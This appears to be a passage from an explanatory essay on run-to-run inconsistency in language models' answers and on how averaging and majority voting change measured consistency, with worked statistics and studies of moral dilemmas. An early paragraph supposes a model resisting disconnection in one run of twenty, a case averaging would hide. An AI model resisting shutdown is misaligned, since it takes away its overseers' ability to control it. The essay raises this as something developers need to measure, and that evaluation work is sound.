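The responses discussed so far were verdicts or ratings from a fixed list. Hägele and colleagues also studied free-form answers, using questions about risks from advanced AI. The questions originally came with answer options, one of which was marked as the answer a safe system should give. The researchers removed the options, so there was no target answer. They embedded each answer, excluding the reasoning before it, and calculated the variance of the embeddings for each question. Answers varied more on questions that drew longer reasoning.

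If every embedding has length 1, this variance has a simple interpretation. Let x be the embedding of a random run and m the average embedding. Then

E|x − m|² = 1 − |m|²,

and |m|² is the average cosine similarity of two independent runs. The variance is therefore one minus the average similarity between runs, so, like the similarity scores for health advice, it does not show whether the conclusion changed. Two answers that accept being switched off, one because people should control AI systems and the other because the model has no wish to continue, may be further apart than two similarly worded answers that disagree about whether to accept it.

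The result also compares different questions, some of which probably draw long reasoning because there is more to say about them. It does not show that a long run on one of these questions is less predictable than a short run on the same question. The researchers found that effect on science questions and coding tasks, which have answers that can be checked.

In their example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it responded differently in nearly every sample. A developer would want to know whether these responses differed in substance. One could classify each as accepting disconnection, resisting it or expressing no preference, and compute run-to-run agreement on the categories. The variation would be mostly harmless if the model accepted disconnection every time but gave different reasons. If it resisted in one run out of twenty, however, averaging the runs would hide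 the answer a developer most needs to know about.

### How steady people are

People also answer moral questions inconsistently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. The patients differed on eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six came back twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that participants would not remember them.

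The 404 people who completed at least three sessions with valid responses departed from their usual choice in a repeated comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so least often when nearly all the features favoured the same patient. Answers also varied more among people who considered more features and modestly more among those who took longer to respond. The last pattern resembles the greater variation in models' longer traces and is similarly hard to interpret, because people may take longer over a choice when they are close to undecided.

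Models may be steadier than people, but the comparison below does not establish it. The four models that judged Reddit posts gave inconsistent answers in 3.9 to 13.4 percent of sets of three. If a person departs from their usual choice with probability d, three of their answers will not all match with probability 3d(1 − d). An average departure rate of 6 percent then implies disagreement in 9 to 17 percent of sets of three, depending on how the rate varies across people, and a rate of 20 percent implies 30 to 48 percent.

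But the tasks were very different. Keswani and colleagues repeated comparisons that people had disagreed about in a pilot study, while more than half of the models' verdicts on the Reddit posts blamed only the other party, which is usually the easiest verdict to repeat. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.4, and a higher setting would probably have made them less consistent. A fair comparison would give people and models the same dilemmas.

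People can also change their minds between sessions, which a model with fixed parameters cannot do between independent runs. Keswani and colleagues tried to separate real changes of view from noise by using each participant's 60 answers per session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. Some people gave steadily more weight to their most important feature, which could mean that their views had become clearer or that they were tired. Others kept similar weights from session to session but still changed their answers to the repeated comparisons, and a third group changed both their weights and their answers. The researchers conclude that choices alone often cannot show why a person's answer changed.

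### A dilemma answered 50/50

Suppose a model must choose which of two patients receives a kidney. Patient A has waited seven years, while Patient B has waited four years and has two young children. In 100 runs, the model chooses each patient 50 times.

The model may judge the two patients' claims equal and name one only because the question requires an answer. It may alternate between two considered positions, treating waiting time as decisive in some runs and the children's needs as decisive in others, with a defensible case for each choice. Or a chance difference in early wording may tip the run towards one patient, with the rest of the trace justifying that choice. As with the 70/30 question, counting the answers from more runs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

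Changing the question gives better evidence, for example by letting the model say that neither patient has the stronger claim. An indifferent model should usually take this option, while a model that alternates between firm positions should rarely do so. The option should be worded in several ways, because the label can affect how often models choose it. In the healthcare study's follow-up test, the models chose the third option in 73 to 79 percent of trials when its label meant leaving the choice to chance, but in 59 percent when the label was "decline to choose". A model may also judge that waiting time and dependent children cannot be compared, rather than that they are equal, so the options should include both judgements.

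Another change is to make one patient's claim slightly stronger, for example by giving Patient A one more month on the waiting list. If the model treated the claims as exactly equal, this should tip nearly every run towards Patient A. If the runs follow two different principles, the split should barely move, because a month makes no difference to a run that gives priority to children. Smolin and Wilder's formula for how decisions depend on belief can show how large the change might be, if z stands for the strength of the case for Patient A. If the extra month raises z from 0.50 to 0.52, a model with a sharpness β of 20 would choose Patient A in 83 percent of runs instead of 50, but one with a β of 1 would do so in only 52 percent. An unchanged split could therefore come from firm principles or from a model that responds weakly to small differences.

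The traces can help distinguish indifference from a principled choice. An indifferent run should weigh both claims and choose near the end, so resampling from halfway through should still give about a 50/50 split. A run that has adopted a principle should keep its verdict when resampled after that point. But a verdict can also become stable by chance, if an early phrase commits the model to Patient A. A reason that predicts the verdict therefore does not necessarily reflect a considered position.

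A considered position should apply beyond the case that prompted it. After a run chooses Patient A because of the longer wait, a researcher can ask in the same conversation about two families waiting for public housing, one that has waited longer and one with younger children. If the run is applying a general principle, it should usually favour the longer wait again. But the earlier choice will also influence the model simply because it is in the text, as it seems to have done in the healthcare study, where answers were less uniform in fresh conversations. As a control, the researcher can insert a verdict for Patient A without any reason and measure how far this alone shifts the housing answer.

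| Observation | Indifference | Two considered positions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer "neither has the stronger claim" | Most runs choose it | Few runs choose it | Unclear |
| Strengthen Patient A's claim slightly | Nearly all runs choose A | Split barely moves | Split may barely move |
| Resample from halfway through a trace | Still near 50/50 | Mostly the original verdict | Often the original verdict |
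| Ask a related dilemma in the same conversation | No link to the first verdict | Same principle decides | Little link beyond the effect of repeating a verdict |

Swapping the order in which the prompt names the patients is also useful, but it cannot separate indifference from chance, because someone who sees no difference between two options has to choose on some irrelevant basis, such as which comes first. If the swap changes the split between answers sharply, that is mainly evidence against the idea that the model alternates between two principles.

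A more thorough test, based on Keswani and colleagues' design, could give a model 60 varied comparisons in each of many separate sessions and estimate its weights in each. If the weights are nearly the same in every session and answers change only on close comparisons, the model is nearly indifferent on the original dilemma. If some sessions consistently favour waiting time and others dependants, it alternates between positions. If no set of weights predicts the answers within a session, chance is the likelier explanation. Each session would also need to start with different comparisons in random order, since an accidental first choice could otherwise set the pattern for the rest and be mistaken for a principle.

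## What averaging over runs does to a verdict of inconsistency

Researchers often test a model's consistency by asking one question in two wordings and counting how often the answers conflict. If they run each wording only once, the count includes conflicts that would also appear between two runs of the same wording. Combining several runs of each wording removes much of this run-to-run variation, but it leaves some inconsistencies and can create new ones.

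Averaging over runs gives the share of runs that reached each answer, or the mean of their stated probabilities, while voting keeps only the most frequent answer. If nine of fifteen runs answer A and six answer B, averaging gives 0.6 for A and voting gives A.

### Where voting over runs comes from

The practice goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought per question, discarded the reasoning, and took the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 percent with one greedy chain to 74.4 percent. They explained that correct chains end in the same answer even when they take different routes, while mistaken chains tend to end in different answers.

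Weighting each answer by the probability the model gave to its chain, adjusted for length, scored 74.1 percent. This was about the same as a plain count, because the model gave nearly all its chains similar probabilities. Voting did not help where the runs carried no information. On a task that asked whether a coin was still heads up after several flips, voting moved the smallest model's accuracy from 50.4 to 50.5 percent.

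Voting remains a standard technique. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes, with diminishing returns after about 40. This holds only for questions where the correct answer is the most common one. If a model is right in 40 percent of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a majority vote over five runs is right 32 percent of the time, and a vote over fifteen runs is right 21 percent of the time.

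The name "self-consistency" can mislead. Wang and colleagues used it for agreement among chains that answer the same prompt. A model whose chains give the same answer to one wording of a question may still give a different answer to another wording.

### What votes do to a comparison of two wordings

Suppose a model's answers to two wordings of a question have the same distribution, 70 percent A and 30 percent B. If a researcher runs each wording once, the two answers will disagree 42 percent of the time, and the researcher might call the model badly inconsistent even though the wording has no effect on how often it gives each answer. With a majority vote of five runs per wording, each vote gives A with probability 0.84, and the votes disagree 27 percent of the time. With fifteen runs per wording, they disagree about 10 percent of the time.

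Voting has the opposite effect when the wordings differ slightly and the model is close to undecided. If the probability of A is 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under the other, single runs disagree 50.5 percent of the time. As the number of votes grows, the majority answer settles on A under the first wording and B under the second, so the rate of disagreement approaches 100 percent.

Voting can also hide a large difference between two wordings. If A has a probability of 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under the other, both votes settle on A with enough runs. The table shows how often the two wordings give different answers in each case.

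| Runs per vote | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 27% | 52% | 41% |
| 15 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 74% | 16% |
| Very many | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With very many runs, the majority votes in the table disagree only for the pair of wordings whose distributions differ by 0.10, and they agree for the pair that differs by 0.40. This is because a majority vote depends only on whether an answer's probability is above or below one half. Single runs do little better at separating the three cases, since their disagreement rates are all between 42 and 51 percent.

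A better comparison uses repeated runs of each wording. Let p be the probability of A under the first wording and q under the second. Two runs of different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same wording disagree, on average over the two wordings, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves (p − q)², the disagreement that the change in wording adds. In the three cases it is 0, 0.01 and 0.16. With more than two answers, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions.

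The subtraction works with only two runs per wording if there are enough questions, because the chance variation averages out across them. Measuring a difference on one question takes many more runs. To distinguish 0.55 from 0.45, with the difference at twice its standard error, a researcher needs about 200 runs of each wording. With 15 runs of each, the standard error is 0.18, nearly twice the difference. Researchers should therefore report the distributions and the number of runs as well as the votes. "A under one wording and B under the other" suggests that the model reversed itself, but from "A in 55 of 100 runs, and A in 45 of 100" a reader can see that the evidence for any difference is weak.

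### Averages and votes have different effects on bias

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options over groups of up to 32 runs, then compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. The variance between groups was inversely proportional to group size and the bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, fell as groups grew.

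Both results match theory. The average of E independent draws has the same expected value as one draw and 1/E of its variance. If o4-mini's typical answer to a question is wrong, averaging 32 runs gives the same wrong answer with less variation.

Voting would also have changed the bias. Suppose each run produces either the correct answer or the same wrong one. The table uses the Brier split described earlier.

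| Chance that a run is right | How runs are combined | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | One run | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 60% | Average of 15 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 60% | Vote of 15 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 40% | One run | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 40% | Average of 15 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 40% | Vote of 15 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

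On the 60 percent question, the same fifteen runs give an error-incoherence of 0.09 when averaged and 0.79 when combined by vote. Averaging does not change the bias but removes nearly all the variance. Voting pushes the answer towards the more common option, which reduces the bias when that option is correct and increases it when it is not. Whether combining runs "makes a model more coherent" therefore depends on how they are combined.

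Hägele and colleagues also note that ensembling is impractical when a model acts in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions. An agent can still compare fifteen drafts of an email before sending one. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to reduce variance in a similar way.

### Inconsistency that more runs do not remove

Averaging over reruns of a prompt cancels out differences between them, but not an effect of the prompt itself. The most detailed evidence comes from Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. It used 1,353,104 separate calls at temperature 1 about 20 moral dilemmas. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or harms someone for a greater good, and the other keeps to the rule.

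The basic test asks whether the model approves of the first course and, in a separate call, whether it opposes that course. A model that answers yes to one should answer no to the other. Many models answered yes to both or no to both far too often. Huang separated possible causes, since a "yes" is at once a particular word, the first or second option in the prompt, and a positive verdict on the question.

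To separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position, the study also reversed the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no". For each order, let d be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" expresses endorsement, minus the probability when "no" does. A coherent model has d = 0. Half the sum of the two values of d measures the pull of the word, which doesn't change when the order is reversed. Half the difference, the "yes"-first value minus the "no"-first value, measures the pull of the position.

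Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off had the largest contrast, d = −0.91 when "yes" came first. The study splits this into −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position, which implies d = −0.49 when "no" came first. The model favoured the word "no" and the option printed last, so it tended to answer "no" whether the question asked about approval or opposition. The size of the contrast is uncertain because only 43 percent of the planned sets of matched answers were complete.

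Voting over reruns would hardly help this model. If the majority votes on the two questions give the same verdict on a dilemma, the probabilities for those questions lie on the same side of one half and differ by at most 0.5. For the average difference to reach 0.91, the votes must contradict each other on at least 82 percent of dilemmas, or 15 of the 18 in the main analysis, however many runs go into each vote. The main analysis excluded the two dilemmas about vets because some providers' models refused to answer them.

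Answering "no" to both questions can be coherent, since a person may neither approve nor oppose. But Sonnet 4.5's preference for negative answers came mainly from the word "no" itself, because it disappeared when the study asked models to reply "A" or "B" and varied which letter meant yes. A model with no opinion should still have chosen the letter for "no" both times. Models also rarely declined to take a side when they could. When asked to state a decision in their own words, they committed to one of the courses in 97.5 percent of 23,035 responses.

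GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off showed a different pattern in the letter format. Its contrast on ordinary yes-or-no questions was only −0.08, so it would have passed a standard test. With letters, it favoured whichever answer affirmed the question by +0.42, and it also favoured affirming answers with other pairs of labels. Huang describes this as an attachment to the affirmative verdict that the standard test conceals. But the standard test measures the sum of a preference for affirming and a preference for the word "yes". Either Luna also avoids the word "yes" about as strongly as it favours affirming, or the letter format creates a preference that ordinary questions don't.

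Later results in the same study make the second explanation more plausible. Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the opposite course, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's preference for affirming then shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the intervals included zero. The inconsistency appeared with every set of labels, so it does not come from run-to-run noise, but its size depends on how the researcher reverses the question.

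### Identical reruns, different wordings

The study's most direct evidence on reruns comes from a separate set of questions, which asked models to rate how acceptable a course of action was on a numerical scale. Each question had 24 equivalent forms, which differed in the scale, the wording, whether high numbers meant acceptable or unacceptable, and which of the two courses the model rated. Huang repeated most of these forms four or five times, and 40 percent of the repeated combinations of dilemma and form got identical answers every time, with a range of 9.5 to 78.5 percent across configurations. Because these were ratings, the 40 percent does not directly measure how often yes-or-no answers repeat.

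In the typical configuration, variation between reruns accounted for only 9.8 percent of the variance in results across forms. The other 90 percent came from the forms themselves, mostly from whether the question asked if an action was "acceptable", "right" or something one "should" do, and from the direction of the scale. Averaging over unlimited reruns would reduce the standard deviation across forms by only about 5 percent, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The share due to reruns was highest, at 28 percent, for Luna at low reasoning effort.

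Averaging over question forms is more useful. If p₊ is the probability that the model endorses a course when "yes" expresses endorsement, and p₋ the probability when "no" does, then p₊ + p₋ − 1 estimates the model's stance, and any bias towards one word cancels out if it is equal in both forms. A separate model recorded the stances that models stated in their own words, and these had a median correlation of 0.87 with both this estimate and the stance from the numerical ratings. Most of these models therefore lean fairly reliably one way or the other on each dilemma, but a single yes-or-no question can hide that lean.

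The study's model of how answers respond to wording also shows when votes will conflict. Let θ be the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to 1, m the push that the form of the question gives, and s how gradually answers change with stance. Then

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s)).

With very many runs, a vote depends only on the sign of θ + m or θ − m, which determines whether the probability is above or below one half. The votes therefore conflict whenever the push m is larger than the size of the stance θ, whatever the value of s. For example, if θ = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the votes conflict because θ + m = 0.3 and θ − m = −0.1. Single runs, however, do depend on s.

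| s | p₊ | p₋ | Single runs of the two forms disagree | Two runs of one form disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 88% | 11% |

Both values of s are within the range that Huang estimated, from 0.03 to 0.95. In the first row, the form of the question hardly matters, and nearly all the disagreement would appear even with a single form. In the second row, the answer depends almost entirely on the form. Majority votes over very many runs conflict in both cases, so they cannot distinguish them. The formula also explains why the bias almost vanished on dilemmas where a model had a strong view. If θ is 0.8, a push of 0.2 leaves the vote unchanged.

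More reasoning reduced some of the biases but not all of them. Sonnet 4.5's contrast moved 0.70 closer to zero when it reasoned. In Sonnet 4.6, the maximum setting nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word. The evidence about long chains of thought is limited, since Sonnet 4.6 wrote a median of only 656 reasoning tokens at that setting, and at low effort both it and Sonnet 5 wrote none in over 96 percent of calls. There were also only 18 dilemmas, and they are well known, so they may have been in the models' training data.

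### When a vote contradicts itself

Voting can also produce an inconsistent result from runs that are each consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes this problem for groups of people, using a court case in which three judges should find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If three runs of a model take the place of the judges, with A standing for "the contract was valid" and B for "the defendant broke it", the runs might answer as follows.

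| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | True | True | True |
| Run 2 | True | False | False |
| Run 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each run is logically consistent, but the majority accepts A and B and rejects their conjunction. A consistency test applied to the majority answers would find a contradiction that does not appear in any single run.

Taking more runs can make contradictions more frequent. Suppose the model produces run 1's pattern 40 percent of the time and each of the other two patterns 30 percent of the time. A and B are then each true in 70 percent of runs, and their conjunction is true in 40 percent. The majority votes on the three statements contradict each other whenever no single pattern has a majority. This happens 22 percent of the time with three runs, 36 percent with five, 69 percent with fifteen and about 98 percent with 101.

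List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. No procedure always produces collective judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction if it accepts every possible combination of consistent individual judgments, treats individuals alike, and decides every proposition by the same rule from the individuals' judgments on that proposition. The theorem covers two-thirds majorities and unanimity rules as well as simple majorities.

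A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the conditions. It could vote only on the premises, A and B, and derive the conclusion, which would find the defendant liable. This requires the group to agree on which claims are premises, and it can produce a conclusion that nobody holds. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees vote on whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each of the three reasons for the measure has a majority, but all three employees reject the proposal because each doubts a different reason. A group could also adopt all of one member's judgments. For a model, that means using a single run, which brings back the run-to-run variation that voting was meant to remove.

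Averaging avoids the contradiction if the researcher reports probabilities without rounding them. In the three-run example, A and B each average 2/3 and their conjunction averages 1/3. These numbers are coherent, as are the 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 of the larger example. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this method linear pooling, the weighted or unweighted average of several people's probabilities. It preserves coherence because the relevant laws of probability are linear. If every run satisfies P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so does their average. Rounding brings the contradiction back, since 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 round to yes, yes and no.

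The method also requires coherent runs that answer every question, as *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* notes about human forecasters. Reasoning models often don't meet the second requirement because some runs end without an answer. Suppose that run 1 stops after judging A and B. The average for the conjunction then comes from runs 2 and 3 alone and is 0, while A and B still average 2/3. These averages are incoherent, because if A and B each have probability 2/3, their conjunction must have probability at least 1/3. A researcher should therefore exclude incomplete runs from all three averages, even though this may bias the sample towards runs in which the model had less difficulty with the question.

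The coherence argument also assumes that the model judges all the propositions together in each run. Researchers often ask about A, B and "A and B" in separate prompts, so no run includes judgments of all three. The averages can then break the laws of probability. This may partly explain why models in the results of Matta and colleagues, described earlier, were sometimes more confident in the answer to a two-step question than in one of its steps.

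### What an averaged answer describes

An average over runs describes how the model tends to answer, and a vote identifies its most frequent answer, which is one candidate for what the model believes. Neither describes the reasoning behind the reply a particular user receives. A user who asks once gets one trace and one answer. If the model splits 70/30 between two answers, three users in ten get the less common one, even though votes of fifteen runs nearly always give the more common one and make the model look consistent.

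Averaging probabilities across runs can also create a link between claims that appears in no single run. Suppose one run gives A and B a probability of 90 percent each and treats them as independent, so it gives their conjunction 81 percent. Another run gives each 10 percent, also treats them as independent, and gives the conjunction 1 percent. The averages are 50 percent for A, 50 percent for B and 41 percent for both. If A and B were independent, the last figure would be 25 percent, so the averages imply a strong link between them. That link comes only from the difference between the two runs.

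An answer chosen by vote doesn't come from a single chain of thought. Wang and colleagues' procedure discards the reasoning and keeps the answers, so ten winning runs out of fifteen may have reached A by several methods, some of them flawed. A company that takes votes without telling the user could show one of the winning traces as an explanation. That trace would explain how one run reached A, but the system answered A because ten runs did. If the user corrects an error in the trace, the correction may not apply to the other nine.

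Voting can also change who is affected by an inconsistent model. Suppose a company uses a model to decide on interviews, and the model would invite one applicant in 46 percent of runs and another in 54 percent. If the company takes a majority vote of 101 runs for each applicant instead of using a single run, their chances become about 21 and 79 percent. An audit that reran the votes would find fewer changed decisions than one that reran single runs. But voting has widened the gap between the applicants from 8 points to about 58, and the original gap may have come only from the order of the sections in their résumés.
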